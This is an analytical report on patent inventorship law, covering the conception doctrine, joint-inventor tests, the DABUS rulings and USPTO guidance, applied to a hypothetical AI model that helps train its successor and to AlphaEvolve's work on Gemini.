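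A CVC notebook page from 1 March 2012 shows the parts of the system and the label "target DNA in mammalian cell". The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, had the system working in mammalian cells by 5 October, and CVC dated its success to 31 October. Under the law that governed these patents, CVC could still win if it had conceived the invention before Broad's success and worked diligently afterwards. The United States now favours the first inventor to file, but conception still determines who is an inventor.

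The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the US patent office, ruled for Broad in 2022, relying heavily on emails in which CVC's scientists doubted their results. The Federal Circuit set that decision aside. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025) explains that the Board had wrongly required CVC to show that its invention was known to work. CVC needed more than a general hope but less than certainty, and its scientists' doubts mattered only if they led to substantive changes in the idea. The Board also had to consider whether other scientists could have carried out the invention with routine methods.

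In its *Decision on Priority* (2026), issued on 26 March, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board nonetheless ruled against CVC again. It found that CVC had not conceived the invention before Broad made it work. CVC pointed to several laboratories that succeeded within months of its announcement. The Board replied that these laboratories had more than ordinary skill and that at least some had altered the guide RNA. Experienced researchers working with CVC had failed in worms and zebrafish. In July one of CVC's inventors, Martin Jinek, wrote that there were "just too many parameters to optimize at this point". Another, Jennifer Doudna, was still proposing different versions of Cas9 and the RNA on 24 October.

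CVC's best answer was that its successful experiment used a guide-RNA design the team had made by May. But the Patent Trial and Appeal Board noted that the team had also been trying other designs and found no sign that it had settled on a combination. So a team can have the right component among its candidates without having conceived the invention. The Board also counted CVC's seven months of diligent work against it, as a sign that more than ordinary skill was needed.

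Both rulings have critics. *A “Bare Hope of A Result”* (Sherkow, 2025) calls the Federal Circuit's opinion self-contradictory and in tension with the doctrine of conception. *The Decision on Priority* (Noonan, 2026) points out that the Board held no oral hearing before ruling for Broad again, and finds little evidence that the court's criticism changed the Board's approach. According to WSGR's *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* (2026), related cases involving two other companies are still paused, and settling who owns the rights could take several more years.

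### Recognising what has been made

A successful experiment does not establish an invention if nobody notices the success. In the CRISPR dispute, the Board found that the zebrafish experiments produced at best one positive result, which no one recognised at the time. CVC therefore couldn't use that result to show that it had made the invention before Broad.

*Silvestri v. Grant* (1974) concerned a new form of the antibiotic ampicillin. The court held that someone who makes an invention by accident, without appreciating it, does not defeat the claim of a later person who is the first to recognise it. The inventor has to realise that something new exists and has the claimed features, but doesn't have to know why it works.

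The sixth AZT patent involved a similar question. It covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Broder and another NIH scientist, Robert Yarchoan, saw this effect in the first study on patients, in July 1985. Burroughs Wellcome argued that stopping the virus would inevitably raise the count, so the NIH scientists had merely observed a result of the company's invention. The majority sent the question back to the trial court, which had to decide whether the company's scientists had actually thought of the effect. It was not enough that a skilled person could have predicted it. This prediction was uncertain anyway, because an earlier drug, suramin, had shown some activity against HIV without an apparent rise in T-cells.

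In his dissent on this patent, Lourie compared the majority's position to treating pain relief with aspirin as one invention and triggering aspirin's pain-relieving mechanism as another. The majority replied that nobody had asked it to decide whether the two inventions were the same. If they are the same, Lourie's argument is hard to rebut.

The staff who adopted Model A's compute-saving change had measured the 15% saving, so they recognised what the change did. Not knowing why it worked would not count against them. But recognising the value of someone else's finished idea is not the same as conceiving it. US law does not accept an AI system as an inventor, so the change might have no inventor.

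### Model A's code and ideas

Most of the training code that Model A writes for Model B probably falls under reduction to practice. If the engineers' specifications describe what each program must do and how, only ordinary programming remains. Writing 80% of the lines, or writing them better than the engineers could, does not change this. Broder and Mitsuya also did work that the inventors could not easily have done themselves.

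However, advances in AI make "ordinary skill" harder to define. Once every engineer has Model A, an ordinary engineer can turn a much vaguer instruction into a working program. A court could include the use of Model A in ordinary skill, and a person's conception would then count as complete with less detail. As AI systems improved, more of their work would count as routine and their measured contribution would shrink. A regulator should avoid this result by fixing the skill level, perhaps at what an engineer could do without AI.

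For research ideas, the detail of a proposal matters more than the number of proposals. One of Model A's 200 proposals might be to give rare examples more weight in training. That is a research plan, because the researcher still has to decide which examples count as rare, how much weight to give them and when to apply it, and those decisions may amount to conception. But if Model A supplies the exact formula and a schedule for using it, the researcher who tests the proposal is in much the same position as the NIH scientists.

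Choosing one proposal from 200 is harder to classify. The CRISPR decision suggests that a team has not conceived an invention while it is still moving between candidates, so settling on one can complete a conception. But CVC's scientists chose among candidates they had devised themselves, unlike the researcher. The Pannu factors, the three-part US test for joint inventors, determine whether a choice is a large enough contribution.

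### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, its automated search system, to improve the code that trains its Gemini models. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes how a user gives the system a problem statement in ordinary language and a starting program, typically a naive solution. The user also supplies an evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. Language models then write each new candidate by modifying earlier high-scoring programs, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

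In 2025 Google DeepMind reported using AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplied large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. It split each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the rule for choosing block sizes affected its speed. Engineers gave AlphaEvolve a starting rule and a set of realistic table sizes. They used half of the table sizes for the search and kept the other half to test whether the new rule worked more widely. They scored each rule by the kernel's measured running time on Google's chips.

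The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' existing rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel had therefore taken only about 5% of training time. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so an existing Gemini helped to train later ones, just as Model A helped with Model B.

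Who conceived the improvement depends on how a patent claim describes it. If the claim covers a method of choosing block sizes by scoring a language model's suggestions on real chips, the people who designed that method conceived it. If it covers the particular rule AlphaEvolve found, they probably did not. Before the search, the engineers knew what they wanted the rule to do but could not have written it down. Their position resembles Fritsch's before he had the EPO gene, except that their search method worked. Under the *Amgen* judgment, a working method isn't enough for conception without a definite idea of what it will produce.

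A regulator has no patent claim to define the invention, so it would have to choose between these descriptions. The project was human work with an AI tool if it is described as a search procedure, but its central idea came from an AI system if it is described as a block-size rule. Neither description shows how much a 1% saving in training time should matter, because conception identifies the source of an idea, not its importance.

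### Is machine learning too experimental for the distinction?

Machine learning researchers often cannot tell whether a change will help until they train a model with it. They find many settings by trial and error, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The AZT judgment accepts an earlier ruling that there is no conception when researchers reach results through "what amounts to trial and error". If all machine learning worked this way, every idea would be conceived only when an experiment succeeded. There would be no separate stage of execution, and even the code Model A wrote to run an experiment might count as part of the idea.

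The Federal Circuit rejected this argument as a general rule. Uncertainty can prevent conception when it concerns the particular idea, but not when it concerns only the field as a whole. The court took the same view in *University of Pittsburgh v. Hedrick*, a 2009 case about stem cells from fat tissue. GEN (2009), a biotechnology magazine, reported that a collaborator who proves that an idea works faces the same inventorship standard in chemistry and biology as in any other field. In legal scholarship, *The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice* goes further and sets out arguments for abandoning the rule that conception sometimes has to wait for success.

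Much of machine learning fits the ordinary rule quite well. A researcher who writes down a new formula for adjusting a model's weights has a definite idea, even if the formula has only a one-in-ten chance of helping. Other results look more like the EPO gene. Suppose a company trains fifty small models on different mixtures of text and finds that one works best when 17% of the text is computer code. Nobody had that figure in mind beforehand, though someone may well have had the idea of testing different mixtures. If such testing is routine, finding the figure takes only ordinary skill.

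Model B's weights are an extreme case because no person could hold billions of numbers in mind, even after training. Under *Amgen*, an inventor can also define a chemical by how it is made. By analogy, people could conceive Model B as the product of a specified training process. But Model A wrote 30% of the post-training examples and graded Model B's answers, so a full description of the process would include many choices that no person made.

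Even when the result of a search surprises everyone, people still choose the goal, write the scoring rule and decide whether to use the answer. These choices can take a lot of thought. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months refining their goals and discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A detailed scoring rule can narrow the possibilities until the search only has to fill in a few numbers.

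But scoring rules vary widely in how much of the solution they contain. A score based on running time rewards a faster kernel without indicating how to make one faster. Fritsch had a clear goal, and even the strategy that eventually worked, but the court still did not credit him with conceiving the gene. The evaluator also makes most of the selections, so a person may see only the winner. Some newer systems automate more of the thinking as well. DeepEvolve, described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), adds research and idea generation to this kind of search, and it improved on the starting algorithms in all nine of its benchmarks. People who use such a system may contribute little beyond the goal and the scoring rule.

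A regulator could compare what people wrote down before a search with what the search returned. This would work well for the block-size rule, where the engineers fixed the goal in advance and the answer was new. It would work less well for the experts who kept revising their goals over many months. If they changed the scoring rule each time AlphaEvolve returned something unexpected, its output helped shape their instructions, and a regulator who looked only at those instructions would overestimate how much of the final idea came from people.

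## How large must a contribution be to make someone a joint inventor?

Under American patent law, two people can be joint inventors even if neither conceived the whole invention alone. The minimum contribution is small, and courts have refused to express it as a percentage. They look at what a person added to the claimed invention and give little weight to the hours or volume of work.

Section 116 of the US Patent Act requires people who make an invention jointly to apply for the patent jointly. They may do so even if they worked apart or at different times, made contributions of different types or amounts, or did not each contribute to every claim. A contribution to one claim is enough, according to *Joint Inventorship*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners.

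Joint inventors still need some connection with each other. In *Kimberly-Clark v. Procter & Gamble* (1992), two makers of disposable nappies disputed who had first invented inner flaps that stop leaks. Kimberly-Clark's Kenneth Enloe conceived his version in spring 1982, and Procter & Gamble's Michael Lawson had a similar idea in January 1985. Another Procter & Gamble employee, Kenneth Buell, had made a nappy with inner flaps in 1979 and 1982. Procter & Gamble asked the court to add Buell as an inventor on Lawson's patent, which would have given the patent an earlier invention date than Enloe's.

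Lawson had worked alone without knowing about Buell's flaps, and Buell learned of Lawson's work only in 1988 or 1989. The Federal Circuit held that two people cannot be joint inventors if they are completely unaware of each other's work. But working under common direction, building on a colleague's report or hearing a suggestion at a meeting could be enough of a connection. The law firm Finnegan quotes a 2004 ruling that describes the required connection as "some open line of communication" during the inventive work or close to it in time.

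### The Pannu factors

Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, designed an artificial eye lens whose supports had rounded loops to keep them from snagging on delicate tissue. In October 1980 he met William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, who suggested making the lens from a single piece of plastic. Pannu then patented a one-piece lens and named himself as the only inventor. He sued another manufacturer, Iolab, which argued that the patent was invalid because it did not name Link as an inventor.

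In *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that a jury could reasonably find Link to be an inventor because of that suggestion, and sent the case back to the trial court. It also listed what a joint inventor must do, in a test that lawyers call the Pannu factors. The person must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant beside the full invention;
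3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these factors is not a joint inventor. The patent office issued guidance applying the factors to people who had invented with the help of AI, but later withdrew it.

Read literally, the words "or reduction to practice" in the Pannu factors could have made the NIH scientists who tested AZT joint inventors, and they would let Model A count as one for writing the code that carried out an invention. Courts have not generally read them this way. In another 1998 judgment, the Federal Circuit repeated that a person who only helps after conception does not qualify. A regulator that copies the Pannu factors into a rule should leave these words out unless it wants to count execution too.

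### Supplying part of the idea

The trial court in *Fina Oil v. Ewen* (1997) set the threshold too high. John Ewen, a chemist at Fina, was trying to make a catalyst for a type of polypropylene. In June 1987 a technician working under his direction may have made a key ingredient, but destroyed it by treating it with acid before anyone could confirm what it was. Abbas Razavi joined the company in September, took over the project and made the ingredient in October. The trial court removed Ewen from the patent because the destroyed sample could not prove that he had conceived the catalyst.

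The Federal Circuit reversed the trial judge's decision. The judge had in effect required Ewen to show that he was the sole inventor, when he needed only to show a significant contribution to the idea that Razavi completed. The Federal Circuit wrote that Section 116 sets "no explicit lower limit" on the amount or quality of a contribution, and that no single dividing line would work in every case. But it also required that the contribution be "not insignificant in quality". A court can therefore reject a trivial contribution, but it cannot require a fixed share of the work, such as a tenth.

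Early work can count towards joint inventorship even when the patent does not mention it. *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020) concerned cancer treatments based on PD-1, a receptor on immune cells. Tasuku Honjo of Kyoto University discovered PD-1 in the early 1990s and suspected that it restrained the immune system. He worked for about a year with Clive Wood of the Genetics Institute and Gordon Freeman of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. They identified PD-L1, a molecule that binds to PD-1. Wood showed that the binding suppresses the immune response, and Freeman found that several kinds of tumour carry PD-L1. A tumour can use PD-L1 to stop immune cells from attacking it.

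Honjo's later patents named neither Wood nor Freeman. The patent owners argued that Honjo's group had conceived the treatment in October 2000, after mouse experiments that Wood and Freeman took no part in. The three men had also published their joint findings that month, so the owners treated those findings as public knowledge. One of the patents claimed the use of antibodies against PD-1 to treat tumours and did not mention PD-L1.

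The trial court nonetheless ordered the patent office to add Wood and Freeman to all six patents as joint inventors, and the Federal Circuit upheld that decision. Nobody would have had a reason to treat tumours with those antibodies without knowing that PD-1 binds to something that restrains the immune response. The appeal judges called the earlier findings "significant building blocks" and refused to discount them even though the collaborators had published part of their work a few weeks before the conception was complete. The owners also pointed out that the patent office had granted Honjo's patents despite an earlier application by Wood and Freeman. The judges replied that a researcher's earlier work can contribute significantly to an invention's conception even if the invention is new and non-obvious compared with that work, because joint inventorship comes from collaboration and concerted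 effort.

### Too small beside the whole invention

In *HIP v. Hormel* (2023), the Federal Circuit found a contribution too small to make someone a joint inventor, even though it appeared in a patent claim. Hormel had patented a two-step method of cooking bacon. A first oven melts some of the fat, which coats the meat and stops condensation from washing away the salt and flavour, and a second oven finishes the cooking. David Howard, who worked for an equipment maker, met Hormel's staff in 2007 and later said that he had suggested using an infrared oven for the first step. The trial court had ruled that he was a joint inventor because one claim listed an infrared oven as a way to preheat the meat, along with a microwave oven and hot air.

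The appeal judges concluded that Howard's suggestion of infrared preheating was insignificant in quality compared with an invention centred on microwave preheating. The patent's description mentioned infrared heating once, as an alternative to a microwave. Two other independent claims required a microwave oven, and none of the worked examples or drawings used infrared. The judges did not need to decide whether infrared preheating was already well known, or whether Howard had enough evidence that the idea was his.

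One sentence of advice can make someone a joint inventor if it supplies an essential feature. *Joint Inventors*, a chapter in a legal treatise, tells how a man named VerHoef designed a harness for his dog, which was dragging a hind paw. His vet suggested a figure-eight strap around the toes and lower leg, and VerHoef built it. VerHoef had done nearly all the work, but in 2018 the Federal Circuit agreed with the USPTO that the vet should have been named on the patent application, because the strap was an essential part of the harness and was not well known.

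This way of measuring depends heavily on what the patent's drafters chose to emphasise. Fellmeth, a legal scholar, notes that lawyers or patent agents nearly always write the claims after the invention is complete, and that the claims may cover more or less than the inventor conceived. If Hormel's lawyers had written a separate claim for infrared cooking, with examples and a drawing, Howard's case would have been stronger without any change in what he said in 2007.

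### Telling people what they could already know

In *Nartron v. Schukra* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that suggesting an already known part did not make someone a joint inventor of a patent claim. Schukra, a supplier of car-seat supports, had hired Nartron to design a controller that would make existing seats massage the driver. One of Nartron's claims added an "extender", the part that pushes the lower-back support outwards. Joseph Benson of Schukra said adding it was his idea, and Nartron's inventors admitted it was not theirs. But some car seats already had extenders, so adding one took only ordinary skill. The court therefore ruled that Benson was not a joint inventor, even though the extender was the only feature the claim added to the claims before it.

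Schukra had also told Nartron what the controller should do. That did not make Benson a joint inventor either, because suggesting a result without a way of achieving it is not enough. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that a customer who asks for a product does not conceive it, even by giving "continuous input on the acceptability of offered products". But they noted that someone who suggests a non-obvious combination of known parts may be an inventor.

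### Two claims out of fifty-five

A small contribution to an invention can bring a large reward. InBae Yoon, a doctor, was developing a safer trocar, a surgical tool that punches a hole in the body wall for cameras and instruments. A trocar's blade can lunge forward as it breaks through and injure an organ. From 1980, Yoon worked for about eighteen months with Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician, whom he did not pay. After they parted in 1982, Yoon applied for a patent without telling Choi and named himself as the only inventor. The patent had 55 claims.

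In 1989 Yoon and Ethicon, which had exclusive rights to the patent, sued a competitor, U.S. Surgical, for infringing claims 34 and 50. Three years later U.S. Surgical found Choi and bought a licence from him for $300,000 at once and up to $100,000 a year for ten years if it won the case. It then asked the court to recognise him as an inventor.

In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), the Federal Circuit agreed that Choi had contributed to claims 33 and 47. He had thought of passing a blunt safety rod through an opening in the blade, and of one of the patent's two mechanisms for holding back a blade that retracts after the puncture. His sketches supported his account, while the trial judge found that Yoon had altered and backdated documents.

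Choi had contributed to less than 4% of the patent's claims, and to neither of the two over which Ethicon was suing. But unless the inventors agree otherwise, each joint inventor owns a share in the whole patent and can license all of it without the others' consent. Every co-owner must also normally join a lawsuit for infringement. Choi would not, so the court dismissed the case.

Judge Pauline Newman wrote in dissent that before 1984 Choi could not have been a joint inventor at all, because he had not contributed to the entire invention. Congress relaxed that rule to suit team research, but in her view it did not mean to give an assistant equal ownership of 53 claims that someone else had invented. The majority replied that the Patent Act refers to joint owners of a patent, not of a claim. The majority's reading of the text is more natural, though Newman's result seems fairer. Companies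 usually avoid the problem by contract. For example, Hormel's four named inventors had all transferred their rights to Hormel.

Choi's mechanism, one of two alternatives, was enough to make him a joint inventor, but Howard's infrared oven, one of three, was not. One difference is that Choi's claim was to a "means" for holding the blade. Under US law, such a claim covers the structures the patent describes for that purpose. The court treated anyone who supplied one of those structures as a joint inventor, unless the structure merely carried out a broader idea that someone else already had. Hormel's patent just listed the ovens. So the way a claim is drafted can decide the outcome even for contributions of similar size.

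A regulator would face a similar problem if it combined a low threshold for contribution with a heavy restriction. The whole of Model B could then face a ban or a waiting period because Model A contributed one idea to one part of the training process.

### If Model A were a colleague

Suppose Model A were a person on the company's staff, and the company applied for patents on the methods behind Model B. Model A would easily meet the collaboration requirement, because it works under the engineers' direction and they build on its results. Whether it met the Pannu factors would depend on what it had devised and what the patents claimed.

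| Model A's work | A claim it would probably not share | A claim it probably would share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Training a model on examples written by another model, as staff planned | Training on worked answers that each contain a deliberate error and its correction, a format Model A devised |
| Grading | Using a second model to score answers against the staff's guide | Deducting points for overconfidence with a formula Model A devised |
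| Automated search | Finding improvements by testing a model's suggestions, as staff planned | The particular change that cut training compute by 15% |
| Run monitoring | Restarting a training job after it fails | Predicting failures from a warning sign that Model A identified |

Model A's synthetic data would probably not make it an inventor, given how the company used it. Someone who writes practice problems to another person's plan has carried out that plan, whether they write two million or ten million. If Model A had devised the error-and-correction format, it would have a good case under the claim in the right-hand column, provided the format was not already well known. A court would have to check that carefully, because Model A learned from published text. But under the *Nartron* reasoning, a non-obvious combination of published ideas could still count.

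Model A's grading would probably fail the test for joint inventorship too, even though it may affect Model B's behaviour more than any other contribution. When Model A applies the staff's scoring guide, it carries out the staff's instructions. Even if a bias in its scores shaped Model B, that bias would not be a definite idea of a new training method. Patent law also has no obvious way to add up millions of small scoring decisions.

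*Dana-Farber* suggests one way grading could count. Suppose Model A generated a report that Model B usually failed when a question contained an irrelevant number, and researchers used this finding to develop a new kind of training exercise. The finding might be a building block of their invention even if the patent claim described only the exercise. If Model A produced only a list of scores and the researchers worked out the pattern themselves, the list would be much weaker evidence of a contribution to conception.

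The automated search is the strongest case for counting Model A as an inventor. If a patent claim covered only the change that saved 15% of the compute, Model A would have supplied everything in the claim and might be the sole inventor. The staff had asked for a saving, but under *Nartron*, asking for a result is not enough to make someone an inventor. Measuring the saving and approving the change would not be enough either.

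The answer is less certain if the change is one step in a claim to a twelve-step training procedure. Link's one-piece design was only one feature of a lens, but the *Pannu* court thought a jury could find it significant. With the same 15% saving, Model A would probably qualify if the patent described the compute-saving change at length and explained the problem it solved. *HIP* would be a precedent against Model A if the patent mentioned the change only once, in a list of three ways to save compute.

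Run monitoring is the weakest contribution. Restarting a failed job is routine and usually happens after people have settled how the training will work, so doing it perfectly every night for three months would not make Model A an inventor. But the *Fina* court recognised that experimental work can contribute to conception, so a new way of predicting failures could count towards inventorship.

The researcher who chose one of Model A's 200 ideas would have difficulty claiming joint inventorship. Approving a finished proposal is like what the customer in *Nartron* does in saying which products are acceptable, and testing it normally counts only as reduction to practice. The researcher would have a better claim if they had combined two proposals in an unexpected way or worked out details that Model A had left open.

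### The British search for the inventive concept

British law puts less weight on who supplied each part of a claim. The Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. In *Yeda v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest court for UK patent disputes, interpreted this to mean the person who came up with the inventive concept. Contributing to the claims is not enough, because they may include elements that were already known.

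The dispute concerned the discovery that a certain type of antibody and a cancer drug worked better when mixed than when chemically joined. Scientists at the Weizmann Institute in Israel said they had made it. Joseph Schlessinger, a former colleague at an American laboratory, had supplied two of the antibodies. After he received a draft of their article, his laboratory's owner applied for a patent on the combination and named him and his team as inventors. Yeda, which held the Weizmann scientists' rights, first asked for a share of the patent. It later asked for all of it, arguing that Schlessinger had supplied a component of the claim but not the idea of the combination. The Lords settled the legal test without having to decide who had made the discovery.

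In another case, Lord Walker described the inventive concept as the "core (or kernel, or essence)" of an invention, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On that description, if eleven of the procedure's twelve steps were standard and Model A's change made the procedure inventive, Model A would be its deviser, even if the patent described the change only briefly. The engineers who put together the other eleven steps would not share the credit merely because the claim included those steps.

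The wording still matters, because British officials look for the concept behind the invention that the patent claims. The Manual of Patent Practice's *Section 13*, which the UK patent office updated in January 2026, notes that those claims can change between the application and the final patent. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the leading judgment in *Yeda*, acknowledged that inventors themselves often do not know exactly where the core of their invention lies. The staff who adopted Model A's compute-saving change would have particular trouble finding it, because they do not know which part of the change produces the saving.

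## What have courts and patent offices decided about AI inventors?

Courts in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Switzerland have all held that only a human can be an inventor. The rulings come from one campaign by Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer who tried to patent two products as the inventions of DABUS, an AI system he had built. The judges interpreted patent statutes and generally took Thaler's account of DABUS as given. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance that came closer to measuring an AI system's role, but it withdrew the guidance in November 2025.

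### Thaler's applications

Thaler filed two British applications in October and November 2018, one for a food or drink container and the other for a light beacon that attracts attention in an emergency. He declared that he was not the inventor and that he had a right to the patents because he owned DABUS. He and his collaborators filed similar applications around the world as test cases. They wanted to establish that AI systems can invent and that their owners can patent the results.

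In the American case, Thaler maintained that DABUS had conceived both products without any contribution from him, and that putting its output into practice took only routine work that any skilled person could do. The USPTO did not dispute this account, so nobody tested it.

In 2021, South Africa granted Thaler a patent that named DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks an application's paperwork but does not examine whether the invention deserves a patent, so the grant carries little legal weight. An Australian judge also sided with Thaler that year, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022.

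### The American and British judgments

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be human, and it saw no need to discuss the nature of invention. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something, and the Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The rest of the Act supported this reading. It requires an inventor to swear an oath about their beliefs, which Thaler had submitted on DABUS's behalf, and it refers to the inventor as "himself or herself" but not "itself".

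Thaler pointed out that other sections of the Act use the broader word "whoever". The judges replied that one of those sections deals with infringement, and a company's ability to infringe a patent doesn't mean it can invent. Thaler also argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure. The judges called this argument speculative and said it had no basis in the text. They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI.

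In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin wrote for a unanimous UK Supreme Court that the "actual deviser" of an invention under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. The court separately rejected Thaler's claim as the owner of the machine, DABUS. The Act allows a patent to be granted to the inventor, or to someone whose right comes through the inventor, such as an employer, "and to no other person". DABUS had no rights to pass on, and owning it did not entitle Thaler to a patent under the Act.

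Lord Kitchin noted that officials could not question Thaler's statements, so whether DABUS created the inventions had "never been investigated". He added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. A regulator that relies on companies to describe their own use of AI would have a similar problem, because a company can often choose the description with the lighter consequences.

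One Court of Appeal judge, Lord Justice Birss, would have let the applications proceed. He agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but reasoned that an applicant only has to name whoever he believes to be the inventor, which Thaler had honestly done. In Birss's view, the patent office did not have to decide at that stage whether the belief was legally correct. His approach would have avoided penalising an applicant for candour, but the Supreme Court disagreed with it.

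The European Patent Office also refused Thaler's application, and its Legal Board of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2021. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court reached the same result in January 2025. It held that Japanese patent law covers only inventions made by natural persons, and left any change to the legislature.

### Naming the person behind the machine

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2024) also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, but it gave Thaler a way to obtain a patent. In June 2024, it held that an applicant can and must name a human inventor even if an AI system found the invention. Thaler could name himself as the inventor and add that he had induced DABUS to generate the invention. The court considered this addition legally irrelevant and therefore no reason to reject the application.

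The human contribution can be quite small. According to Germany's summary for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a person need only have "substantially influenced the overall success". Finnegan's account of the decision adds that the contribution need not be inventive in itself, and that a person can qualify even if the AI system contributed most. The test excludes people who had no influence on the overall success or who only followed instructions.

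Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection* quotes the judges' reasoning that no known system searches for inventions "without any human preparation or influence". That is probably still true, since people chose the problem even in Anthropic's supervision project. Applicants can always name a human inventor under a test that requires so little, but meeting it shows almost nothing about how much the AI system did.

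The staff who asked Model A for a way to save compute and adopted its change might therefore qualify as inventors in Germany, but probably not in the United States.

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly in June 2025. It refused to accept DABUS as an inventor but allowed the application to continue with Thaler named instead. As of September 2026, patent law in the United States, the EU and India still required inventors to be natural persons, according to Singh, Sareen and Joshi's *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*.

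### The 2024 guidance

The question that *Thaler v. Vidal* left open was how much a person must do when an AI system helps. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) required at least one human to have contributed significantly to every claim in a patent. Examiners were to judge the contribution by the Pannu factors, even if only one person had worked with the AI system. The USPTO acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor, but it did not ask examiners to assess them. It set out five principles:

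1. Using an AI system does not cancel a person's own contribution.
2. Giving the system a problem or a general goal is not enough, but a person may contribute significantly by constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution.
3. Building what the system proposes, or recognising its value, is not enough in itself. Changing the output significantly may be enough, and so may a successful experiment with it in some cases.
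4. A person who designs, builds or trains an AI system for a specific problem may be an inventor of what it produces.
5. Owning or overseeing the system does not make someone an inventor.

If no human had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to remove or amend it, because there was no human inventor to name. Examiners would normally presume that an application named the right inventors, but they could ask for more information if they had a reasonable basis for doubt. Applicants also had a duty to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a contribution credited to a person.

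The first of the USPTO's two published examples concerns a transaxle, a part of the drive system, for a remote-controlled car. As IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor* (2024) recounts, two business owners ask a public AI system for an original design. They are not inventors of the design it produces, and one of them does not become an inventor by building it exactly as drawn. They then find that another of the system's designs needs changes to work, and they experiment until they have a good version. They are inventors of that version. The engineer who led the AI system's development is not an inventor of it, because he knew nothing about the transaxle problem.

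### The cancer drug example

The second example, the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, tests the fourth principle. Marisa, a professor, wants a drug that binds to a mutated protein in prostate cancer but not to the normal protein. Her university already has an AI model that predicts how strongly a compound binds to a protein. Lauren, a data scientist, trained it on results from many earlier experiments.

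Raghu, the university's AI expert, runs the model on about 20,000 compounds from a dataset that Marisa suggested. She picks the six with the highest scores. Naz, who works in her laboratory, makes all six and finds that the most promising one also binds to the normal protein, which could cause side effects. Marisa and Naz change its structure to fix this.

Marisa and Naz are the inventors of the new compound. Raghu is not, because he used only ordinary skill to put the data in the required format and sort the scores. Lauren is not an inventor either, because she did not train her model with this problem in mind, even though the whole search depended on it.

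In the second version of the story, Raghu builds a new AI system that redesigns compounds. Marisa chooses five properties the drug should have, such as low toxicity, and combines them into a score for the system to maximise. Raghu trains the system, Marisa makes and tests some of the compounds it generates, and Raghu adjusts the system in response to her results. The finished system then generates the structure of a new compound. Marisa makes it and confirms that it is a good candidate.

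This time Marisa and Raghu are the inventors, even though neither designed the molecule. The USPTO treated their AI system as an essential building block of the invention, much as the court in *Dana-Farber* treated the earlier findings about PD-L1.

By the same reasoning, the engineers who used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training might have qualified as inventors of the block-size rule under the 2024 guidance, even though they probably did not conceive it. They could have pointed to the scoring program and test data they had prepared for that specific problem.

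Lauren's position matters to a regulator as much as Raghu's. If a law on responsibility used the fourth principle, a company that supplied a general-purpose Model A would not count as a contributor to Model B, however much Model A did. A company that built a special version of Model A to improve training methods might count. IPKat warned of a "potentially fine line" between building a system for a specific problem and building one for a more general problem. The distinction is also a poor measure of risk, because the most capable models are useful for AI research even if nobody built them for one particular improvement.

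### The 2025 guidance

Under a new director, John Squires, the USPTO withdrew all of its 2024 guidance. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) confines the Pannu factors to disputes over which of several humans are joint inventors. The factors don't apply when one human works alone with an AI system, because the system is not a person and so can't be a joint inventor. The USPTO now treats AI systems as tools that may "provide services and generate ideas", and compares them to laboratory equipment, software and research databases.

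A single human inventor must meet the ordinary test of conception for every feature of the claimed invention. If several people worked on it, the Pannu factors determine which of them are inventors, whether or not they used AI.

The USPTO alert announcing the change, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), presents it as a return to one standard for all inventions and links it to President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American AI leadership. On the *Patent Docs* blog, Rich and Borella (2025) observe that both versions of the guidance rest on the same Federal Circuit precedents. They attribute the change to a new administration and compare it to sports officials enforcing the same rules with a different emphasis.

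As written, the newer test is stricter for someone who works alone. In 2024 that person needed to make a significant contribution to the invention, but now they must have conceived all of it. However, the USPTO presumes that the named inventors are correct. In the new guidance, it tells examiners to reject applications that name an AI system as an inventor, but it doesn't tell them to look for missing human contributions. The new guidance also drops the passages on asking applicants for more information and on disclosing what an AI system contributed. Rich and Borella expect examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

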